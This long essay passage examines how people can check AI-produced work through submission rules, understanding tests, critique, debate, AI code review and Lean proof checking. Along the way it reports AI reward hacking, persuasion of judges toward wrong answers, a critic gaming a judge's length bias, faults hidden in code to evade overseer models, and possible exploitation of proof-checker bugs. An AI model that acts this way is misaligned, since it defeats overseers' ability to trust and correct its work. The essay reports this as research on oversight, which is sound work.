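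The video could also mislead its viewers. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* cites research suggesting that learners are especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. After a smooth talk, a reviewer could believe they had followed a proof when they had followed only its outline.

The public list of papers submitted to STOC 2027 has 1,665 entries. The two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or many more without new rules. Submissions roughly doubled despite the limit of five per author, though they might have grown faster without it. The final number may be lower, because the committee treats any paper without a video as withdrawn, and the videos were due two weeks after the papers.

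At 25 minutes each, 1,665 videos would last about 690 hours. Split among the committee's 99 members, that would be about seven hours each if one person watched each video, or 21 if three did. The committee has avoided this workload by making the videos optional for reviewers, who may watch one if they find it useful or suspect that the authors don't understand their paper. Reviewers may also reject a paper because of a poor talk, without considering the paper's technical merits.

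Much of the video's effect may therefore come from the work it requires. Someone who submits five AI-written papers and presents them all has to prepare and record around two hours of talks. This restores a little of the effort that used to discourage casual submissions. It is still unknown whether the video also identifies authors who don't understand their papers, because the committee won't announce its decisions until February 2027.

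The machine-learning conference ICLR has chosen a filter that is easier to apply. For 2027 it allows 20 papers per author, but only one if the author has never published at a major conference in artificial intelligence or a related field. A computer can enforce this rule, but the rule measures reputation, not understanding. A newcomer who thoroughly understands two papers can submit only one of them, while an established researcher can submit 20 without showing that they understand any. Theorists haven't settled on an approach. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, a guest post by Braverman (2026), Scott Aaronson's introduction advertises a survey on how FOCS, the other leading theory conference, should change.

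### Fewer papers and harder questions

Universities that hire theorists have a similar problem, but far fewer people to examine. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a statement from a group of theory faculty that proposes two guidelines. The first is that departments should consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and any number of earlier ones. The second is that they should test more thoroughly than before whether the candidate understands those works, for example with a "chalk talk" at the blackboard or longer mathematical interviews.

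The two guidelines depend on each other. A department that interviews six people can question each of them closely about three papers, but not about thirty. Once candidates no longer get credit for the number of papers they produce, they have less reason to produce papers they don't understand.

Experience in Europe suggests that limiting the number of papers, at least, is workable. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, reports that hiring committees there often ask for three papers, and that national research funders in Germany and the Netherlands also judge applicants by a small selection. But those committees mostly use the papers to judge the quality of the work, and a candidate could in principle submit three excellent papers written by an AI. The other half of the American proposal, examining the person, is more important but has less of a track record.

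Asking for fewer papers doesn't guarantee that anyone reads them well. As a department chair, Fortnow asked candidates to submit a single paper and still wasn't sure that someone always read it. Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could check how well candidates understand their research, but suspects that departments would be uneasy about using one. An AI interviewer would make live questioning much less work, but the interviews would need supervision, since a candidate alone at a computer could have a second AI supply the answers.

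### Comparing tests on the payment function

The shop could check the programmer's understanding of `charge` in four ways. The easiest is to ask her for a written description, but she can pass that check by submitting the agent's two sentences.

A colleague could instead question her in person. "Why does the function set the key before the loop?" is a decent question, but she may have read the answer in the agent's notes that morning: every attempt must carry the same key, or the bank won't recognise a retry. "What happens if all three replies get lost?" is much better, because the answer follows from the code and not from the description. But her colleague has to understand the code fairly well to think of it.

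Asking her to predict what a modified version would do avoids some of this difficulty. The colleague moves the second line inside the loop and changes it to:

```python
key = f"{order.id}-{attempt}"
```

Suppose the bank takes the first payment, its reply gets lost, and the second attempt succeeds. How many times does the customer pay? The answer is twice, because the retry has a new key and the bank treats it as a new payment. The colleague can confirm this by running the modified function against a simulated bank, so doesn't need to be an expert to mark the answer. The programmer can't find the answer in a description of the original code. She could guess, but if each question has two equally likely answers, she has only about a 3% chance of guessing five in a row correctly.

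The most demanding test is to repair a fault without AI. The colleague makes the same modification in a practice copy without telling her, and reports only that some customers paid twice on a night when the connection was bad. She then has to find the fault and fix it. This task is the closest to what the shop will need from her in a real emergency, and it tests the skill that differed most between the groups in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. It also takes the longest to set up, because the colleague must plant a fault that is realistic and possible to find. Someone who has worked on other payment systems might recognise this fault without knowing much about the shop's program.

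The times below are rough guesses for this one function:

| Test | Colleague's time | How she could pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 2 minutes | Submit the agent's text |
| Live questions | 10 minutes | Prepare with the agent's notes and get easy questions |
| Predicting a modified version | 10 minutes | Guess, if there are few questions |
| Repairing a planted fault | An hour | Recognise a common fault from experience |

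Except for the written description, these tests are worth little if she can consult an AI during them, and telling people not to doesn't reliably stop them. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after explicit warnings, about 25% did. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked recordings of people's screens. A team that shares an office could sit down together for the tests instead.

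Prediction questions seem the best use of time for routine changes. For ten changes a week, they would take her colleague under two hours, while reading all 12,000 lines at 400 lines an hour would take about 30. Repairs are worth the extra time for code that someone may have to fix at night. With either method, the colleague can test only a few places in each change, so the programmer may understand `charge` very well and know nothing about the other files.

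Passing also doesn't show that the code is right. The programmer might correctly predict that `charge` will wrongly report a failed payment to some customers who have paid. Her prediction would show that she understands the function, but the shop would still have to fix it.

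## Can AI assistance extend what people are able to check?

Somebody still has to check whether the agents' code is right, and a reviewer with ten hours a week can't read all of it. She might have other AI systems look for problems and do only the judging herself. Such methods are called scalable oversight. They give people help, usually from AI, so that they can judge work they could not judge reliably on their own.

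The premise is that judging work can be much easier than producing it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a robot doing a backflip, which a person may be unable to demonstrate but can easily recognise. Other work is too hard to judge directly because its flaws are subtle. An AI that points out the flaws may help, since confirming a flaw usually takes less skill than finding one.

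A person who judges work by judging a debate between AIs understands an argument about the work, but not all of the work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes two AIs arguing over a large pull request until the only open question is which version of a software library the live system uses. A person can settle the dispute by looking up the version, without reading the pull request. She could then explain why one side was right, but not what the code does, so she would not meet most versions of a requirement to understand the work.

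The shop's faulty `charge` function is a convenient example for comparing the methods. It can report a payment as failed after the bank has taken the money.

### Critique

In critique, an AI lists suspected faults and a person checks each one. A good critic would report that `charge` returns False when the bank takes the money but none of its replies arrive. The reviewer can confirm this in a few minutes by following the loop by hand or by running it against a simulated bank that never answers. But the critic might also report, mistakenly, that every retry charges the customer again. The bank charges only once per key, and a reviewer who doesn't notice the mistake may ask someone to change code that works.

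*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a critic of this kind, CriticGPT. OpenAI needed code with known bugs, so it paid contractors to insert subtle ones into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in review. It asked for bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained the model to write the kind they rated highly.

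CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On code with errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because some didn't know the Python libraries involved.

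CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and its longer critiques contained more of them. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they improved the critiques more by removing false alarms than by finding bugs the model had missed. False alarms have remained a problem since 2024. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models systematically overcorrect when judging whether code meets its requirements.

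### Decomposition

Another method is to split the work into parts that people can judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a version called factored cognition, in which a person breaks a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable amount of time. An AI could also propose the split. For the claim that no customer pays twice for one purchase, it might list four smaller claims:

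1. Every attempt to charge for an order carries the same key.
2. The bank charges at most once per key.
3. The function returns False only if the bank has not taken the money.
4. The shop invites a customer to order again only if the function returns False.

Four people could each check one claim, and the person who checked the third would find that it is false. None of them would need to understand the whole payment change.

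However, somebody has to check that the four claims together are enough. If the AI had left out the third, each person could have truthfully reported that their claim was correct, and customers would still have paid twice. Decomposition also doesn't reduce the total checking. Six people who divide up 1,200 lines need at least as many hours between them as one person would, although each has less to keep in mind. To save time, they have to skip some parts, and they need a good way of choosing which.

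### Debate

In debate, an opponent makes that choice. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, and both improve by training on many such games.

Suppose one AI defends the payment change by saying that no customer can pay twice for one purchase. The other says this can happen if all three of the bank's replies get lost. The defender answers that the bank has not taken the money in that case, and its opponent objects that the bank takes the money before it replies. The reviewer can settle the dispute by checking the bank's documentation. She doesn't have to read the other files in the change, because the opponent's case depends on this point.

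The full justification for the change is a huge tree of possible objections and replies, and a debate follows only one path through it. That path is good evidence if the opponent picks the strongest objection. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, where an amateur can't tell whether a professional's move is good but can watch two professionals play to the end and count the score.

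They also give a mathematical example. Suppose an AI says how many prime numbers there are up to a billion, and the judge can only add, subtract and check whether a single number is prime. The AI must also say how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range. If its total is wrong, its count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent points out which half. The same step is then repeated on that half. After about 30 halvings only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

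Their theorem replaces the human judge with a procedure *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. With one AI and no opponent, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) accepts?" These make up the class NP, problems whose solutions are quick to check. Adding an opponent changes the form to "is there an *x* such that, for every reply *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accepts?" Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE includes NP and is believed to be much larger.

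The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge always judges the final exchange correctly. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. For real debates, they rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say people have to test this claim in each setting.

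### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, one with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

Their simplest illustration uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that the number has prime factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater says it has none and splits this into two claims: it has no prime factor below some value *X*, and none above it. The honest debater knows one is false but can't say which without factoring the number, which would take far too much computing power.

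Something similar could happen at the shop. Suppose the defender supports the payment change with 500 plausible claims, one of which is false. The opponent has seen many payment systems and correctly suspects that this one is unsafe, but doesn't know where the error is. If the reviewer checks 20 claims at random, she has a 4% chance of picking the false one. Otherwise she sees a long argument, a doubtful opponent and 20 correct claims, which is almost the same as what she would see if the program were sound.

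Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. They believe many important decisions are not supported by such an argument. An expert may have good reason to be 90% confident of something but be unable to write an argument that a layperson can check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the related point that the version of a computation that a person could judge may be too long even for an AI to write out.

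Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing the rules, in a version called prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability that it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The prover breaks that subclaim down further, and they repeat the process until they reach something a person can judge. The opponent had to find the flaw in the original game, but here the prover has to find a mistake in the estimator's probabilities, so it gains little from an argument whose flaw neither side can locate.

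If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover earns a very small reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can keep a dishonest prover's average reward low. In July 2026 they published a version that corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

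An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. Most studies would still correctly support that conclusion if up to a sixth of all studies were flawed, and ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If a conclusion instead needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10, because ten separate risks of 1% can add up to 10%.

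This is a serious restriction for software. The protocol takes much less work than spelling out the entire argument only when ρ is far below the number of subclaims at each step, and a program that works only if every part works doesn't meet that condition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover supply enough tests to make the program's correctness likely even if the estimator isn't sure about any one of them. At the shop, one test could simulate lost replies and another could compare the bank's records with the shop's orders, so each would catch some errors the other missed. If the prover can't find a stable argument, it loses even when the program is right. This errs on the side of safety, but the shop might have to reject a lot of good code.

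### How well people and models judge debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent experiment with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people across five conditions and asked them two-choice questions about little-known developments in science and technology. In the basic debate condition, each person answered, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic.

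Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, where people questioned a single AI that argued for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. So debate helped people correct false beliefs, but 57.6% is not much better than tossing a coin. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers and gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. This is encouraging for research on debate, but a judgement that is wrong about a third of the time is not reliable enough for approving payment code. Code reviewers might do better, because the debaters had only three turns of up to 100 words and the judges had no program to run.

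A person at work usually faces a single agent defending its own answer, which resembles consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) derives guarantees for this situation from how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. A team would have to measure both rates for its own reviewers before relying on such a guarantee.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI would save more time, but the results are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%.

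*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation. Weaker models judged stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems, and debate helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish that these conditions determine when debate helps, but the pattern is plausible and probably applies to people too, since a reviewer gains little from a critic if she accepts whatever it writes. Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gave most of the benefit.

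Debate can also change what a model learns in training. Wen and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, showed that a model can learn to persuade its judges of wrong answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports the same problem in a model trained on mathematics with a weaker AI as its judge. After a while, the judge increasingly accepted wrong solutions. Adding a critic that argued that each solution was wrong kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the known answers.

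But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs, its critiques grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which prevented the critic from explaining complicated flaws in full.

OpenAI has also tried training models to write solutions that are easier to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) found a tension between a model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems and how easily others could follow its solutions. Elasky and colleagues describe the method as repeatedly training a model to produce solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. A payment change written this way might take longer to produce or be a little less efficient, but the reviewer could understand more of it in an hour.

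All these methods get harder as the gap in ability between the checker and the AI grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured this with four games in which one model tries to get past an overseer model. In one game, a model hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests, and the overseer must detect it. The paper rated general ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a player who is 400 points behind should win about one game in eleven.

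Engels and colleagues then calculated the chance that oversight succeeds when the overseer starts 400 points behind in general ability. Even with a chain of intermediate overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger model, the chance was 51.7% for debate and 10.0% for hidden faults in code, and it was lower still for stronger systems. The figure for code seems to depend on extending trends beyond the models tested, since in the actual games even the strongest attackers got past the weakest overseers only about half the time. The planted faults were also often obvious to humans. These percentages are therefore poor forecasts, but they are a reason not to assume that a method that works on today's models will work on much stronger ones.

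### AI reviewers at work

Companies already use critique on a large scale. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) introduced a tool that sends a team of agents to each pull request. The agents look for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the rest by severity. A person still decides whether to approve the changes.

The company was already using the tool on nearly all its own pull requests. The share that received substantive comments rose from 16% before the tool to 54% with it. The tool reported at least one finding on 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 findings per change. For changes of fewer than 50 lines, the figures were 31% and 0.5. Engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect.

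The rise from 16% to 54% shows that the agents comment on many changes that people would have let through without comment. In one case, the agents warned that a one-line change would have broken a service's login checks, and the engineer who wrote it said they would have missed the problem. But the comment rate doesn't measure what share of faults the agents catch, since a tool that commented on every change would score 100%. The rate of findings marked incorrect is low, but it counts only the false alarms that engineers recognised and reported. Anthropic, which sells the tool, doesn't say how many faults turned up later in code that the agents had passed.

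The agents would probably report seven or eight findings on the shop's 1,200-line change, at a cost of $15 to $25. If the reviewer needs ten minutes for each finding, she will finish in about 75 minutes instead of three hours. With ten hours a week, she could review eight such changes instead of three. In practice the gain may be smaller, since Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up. She would also know only about the seven or eight places in each change that the agents flagged.

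### Do the writer and the reviewer miss the same faults?

If the agent that wrote `charge` assumed that a missing reply means a failed payment, a second copy of the same model might make the same assumption. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) puts this argument in terms of probability. If two reviewers each miss 40% of faults and their misses are unrelated, 16% of faults will get past both. That share rises to close to 40% if they tend to miss the same faults, because the second review then catches almost nothing new.

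The developer paddo (2026) points out in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's published process is Claude. In paddo's own logs, models from other companies carried out 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 found a serious bug. One bug, a refund counted twice after a timeout, was much like the shop's. But the serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and some may have entered the code after Claude's review. It is also hard to say how much using a different model helped without knowing what a second review by Claude would have found.

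Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared two reviews by the same model with reviews by two different models. Song used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

This supports the idea of shared blind spots, but GPT-5.4 may just have been the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the planted errors on the pieces where Song could compare them, which was not significantly worse than the mixed pair. Claude's results also varied from 29 to 56 errors in a single pass. A program matched the comments to the planted errors, and no person checked its output.

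Different models also miss some of the same errors. Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, but based on their separate results, they would have found about 64% if their misses had been unrelated. Song also cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and the errors of larger, more accurate models were more alike. So using a second model from another company probably helps, but the benefit may shrink as models improve.

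*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a pair of models on 116 programming problems, with each model taking a turn as writer and reviewer. The writer produced a solution, and the reviewer then kept or rewrote it without running any code. The table shows how many solutions passed hidden tests before and after review.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before | Passed after | Failures fixed | Working solutions broken |
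|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its own 33 failures on a second look, only five fewer than Claude did, so a model can fix many of its own mistakes. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, it broke more solutions than it fixed. In this experiment, the reviewer's ability mattered more than whether it was a different model. A reviewer that only comments, as Anthropic's does, would do less damage than one that rewrites the code, if the author can tell which comments are wrong.

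It may also help to hide from a model that the work is its own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they would correct in someone else's, and measured this blind spot at 64.5% on average. Starting a new session might remove the blind spot, but in Song's data Claude did only slightly better in a new session than in the one where it had written the work, and the difference could be due to chance.

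A more basic difficulty is that any reviewer needs to know what the code is for. *The Specification as Quality Gate* argues that a reviewer without an outside specification can only compare the code with itself. A model that sees only `charge` might conclude that False means "no confirmation arrived", which is what the function reports. The fault is obvious only to someone who knows that the shop treats False as proof that the customer has not paid. A one-sentence specification written before the work began could give Claude, GPT-5.4 or a human reviewer something to compare the code with.

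### Which aims of the rule AI help can serve

These methods help most with finding faults. Of the three, critique has the best evidence and is the simplest to use. The reviewer understands only an argument, which matters more for the other aims.

She can take responsibility for what she judged. If she sided with the opponent in the debate about `charge`, she can explain that the bank takes the money before it replies and show where she checked this. A record of the debate would also document what she examined, which an ordinary approval doesn't. But she can't take the same responsibility for the hundreds of lines that neither AI disputed. If one of those lines fails, her approval means little more than it would have without the AI's help.

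The methods do even less to keep knowledge in the group. After a decomposition, four people each know one fact about the payment system, and perhaps nobody could repair it if it failed at night. Critique can teach the author something if she works through each finding before changing the code, but if she passes the findings straight back to the agent, the code may improve without anyone learning why.

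AI help works against limiting delegation. If the reviewer can handle eight changes a week instead of three, the shop can delegate more than twice as much work, but the reviewer understands less of each change. Critics and debaters also look for errors, so they may never tell the reviewer about a choice such as the thirty-second wait, which is not an error. To keep control of such choices, the shop would have to ask the agent to list the decisions it made and have a person review them even when nothing is wrong with the code.

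## Can work be accepted because it is proved correct, even if few people understand it?

Critique and debate still require a person to judge part of the argument for a piece of work. In mathematics, a computer can check the entire argument, and mathematicians increasingly depend on this. The shop's reviewer could understand any one of the agents' changes in a free afternoon, but some of the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are hard to understand even for specialists with plenty of time. The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) described many of them as too big for people to digest.

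### How a proof checker works

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones. Lean, introduced by the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura in 2013, is the most popular among mathematicians. An author writes a theorem and its proof as Lean code, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks the proof against the rules of logic. If a proof contains the lines "every order has a number" and "this is an order", the kernel accepts "this order has a number" as the next line because it follows by a rule, whether or not anyone understands why the author included it. A proof with millions of such lines takes more computing time to check than a short one, but checking it doesn't require more insight from the reader.

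Until recently people had to write these proofs by hand. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

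To believe a theorem that Lean has checked, a reader doesn't have to follow the proof, but does have to trust:

- the checker, which must reject invalid steps;
- the axioms, which are the few assumptions a proof may use without justifying them;
- the definitions of the terms in the theorem;
- the statement of the theorem, which must mean what people think it means.

The axioms cause the least trouble. Comparator, a Lean tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors, permits only three standard axioms in its example settings. It also compares the proved theorem with a statement in a separate file. An AI therefore can't pass by proving an easier theorem or by adding the conclusion as an axiom.

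### When the checker has a fault

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers, produced with an AI's help. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel had skipped a check on certain unusual definitions, which made it possible to "prove" any statement. An older version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report.

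Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argued that second checkers were not worth the trouble, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialised in security had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, a second checker, had caught every one. This answers Paulson fairly well, although the mistakes were found by a deliberate search, not in a proof that somebody believed.

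A proof is unlikely to rely on one of these bugs by accident, because an author can reach them only by bypassing Lean's normal checks on what people write. But an AI rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof might look for them. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under heavy human supervision, and proved that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming the version of set theory used in the proof is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so the assurance is partly circular, but a false theorem would now have to get past several different programs.

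Computers also have trouble checking very large proofs. When a mathematician who writes for the Xena blog tried to check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the computer ran out of memory. The check later succeeded on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores. De Moura mentions another Lean project with more than 50 million lines, and concedes that the current way of using additional checkers doesn't scale to that size.

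### When the proof is right and the statement is wrong

The larger risk is that Lean correctly verifies a theorem nobody meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and every *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake would do little harm, because people would fail to prove the statement and eventually ask why.

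A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is worse. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, such as 20 = 13 + 7. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately wrote a misleading version that replaced the equation with a subtraction whose result had to be zero. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the answer is zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 = 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfied the condition for every even number from 6 upwards. Six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because it was valid even though the statement it proved was worthless.

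Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. The company Axiom wrote a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a type of algebraic structure. According to Xena, the theorem's file draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning. At 400 lines an hour, a person could read those in 14 hours, though definitions in advanced algebra surely take much longer to read than ordinary code. Xena reports meeting no one who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof worked, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

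A Lean file may also prove something other than the main result of the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and according to Xena, 290 results came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who reads "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. If so, someone who studies the written proof to understand the theorem may be learning an argument that no machine has checked. The mismatch is no reason to doubt the theorem itself, as long as its Lean statement is right.

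Human review is imperfect too. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, notes that a key theorem in the classification of finite simple groups had a wrong proof, although the theorem is true. OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers because of a sign error, and none of them had a Lean version.

### The Unique Games proof

For theoretical computer scientists, the most striking result in the October release was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

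In a network of points joined by lines, each point gets one of *r* colours. Each line has a rule that pairs off the colours, so that each colour at one end allows exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find. You pick a colour for one point, and the rules then fix the colour of every point connected to it. If this breaks a rule, you try another colour for the first point.

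The problem gets much harder once a few rules have to fail. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) states the conjecture precisely. For every ε above zero, however small, there is a number of colours *r* for which it is NP-hard to tell networks in which some colouring satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the rules from networks in which no colouring satisfies more than a share ε. "NP-hard" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP, which most researchers think is impossible. If they are right and the conjecture is true, then with ε at 1%, no fast method could reliably distinguish a network where some colouring satisfies 99% of the rules from one where the best colouring satisfies 1%.

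The conjecture matters because it settles how well computers can approximate the answers to many other problems. One is Max-Cut, in which you divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. A fast method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number. Before the October release, researchers had shown only that guaranteeing more than about 94% is NP-hard. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that guaranteeing more than the old method's 87.8% is also NP-hard.

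OpenAI's Lean version has 475 files and covers the full statement, according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of the new methods in the release. The Lean version also proves several major earlier theorems instead of assuming them.

Experts struggled with the written version. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, sent her first impressions to her husband, Scott Aaronson, who published them in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She found the paper too badly written for anyone to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied despite known obstacles, and the properties of its central device were scattered across the text, so she asked an AI to collect them. She called the device a "completely new bizarre code" and suspected that a proof based on a more natural code might also exist. On 7 October Aaronson wrote that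 humans appeared to have understood almost none of the new proofs.

People have made some progress since. *What the Machine Invented* isolates the central device, a function whose output rarely changes when a particular kind of noise disturbs the input, even though any large enough family of simple linear tests will detect that noise at least an eighth of the time. Researchers had proposed a different construction for the same purpose in 2018 but couldn't fit it into a full proof. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, mentions that Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a more readable version of the whole proof and got one. But Gasarch thought most or all of the papers were hard to read even for experts. He predicted that people would eventually understand the proofs and write enlightening accounts of them, but that this would take time.

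A strict rule that people must be able to explain work before it is accepted would have excluded this paper, because apparently nobody could explain it when OpenAI released it. But people looking for a better guarantee for Max-Cut could already have learned from it that they should stop looking.

### Authors who verify, simplify and clarify

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song took a different approach in a paper they posted on 23 November 2026. They wrote that an OpenAI model had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. The paper presents a method that researchers had wanted for decades. In a network where each line has a weight, it finds a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of lines that connects all the points with the smallest total weight. The method makes no random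 choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

This paper could meet an understanding requirement, because its named authors worked through the argument and can presumably answer questions about it. Other researchers have divided the work similarly. *A counterexample to the quantum Hedetniemi conjecture* (2026) presents an argument that an AI proposed and the author verified, simplified and organised. The author also checked the paper's results in Lean. In *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol supplied the core of the proof, and the author rewrote the definitions, intermediate results and proofs with Claude's help. Claude then produced a Lean version. The author inspected its definitions but still warns that they could contain errors.

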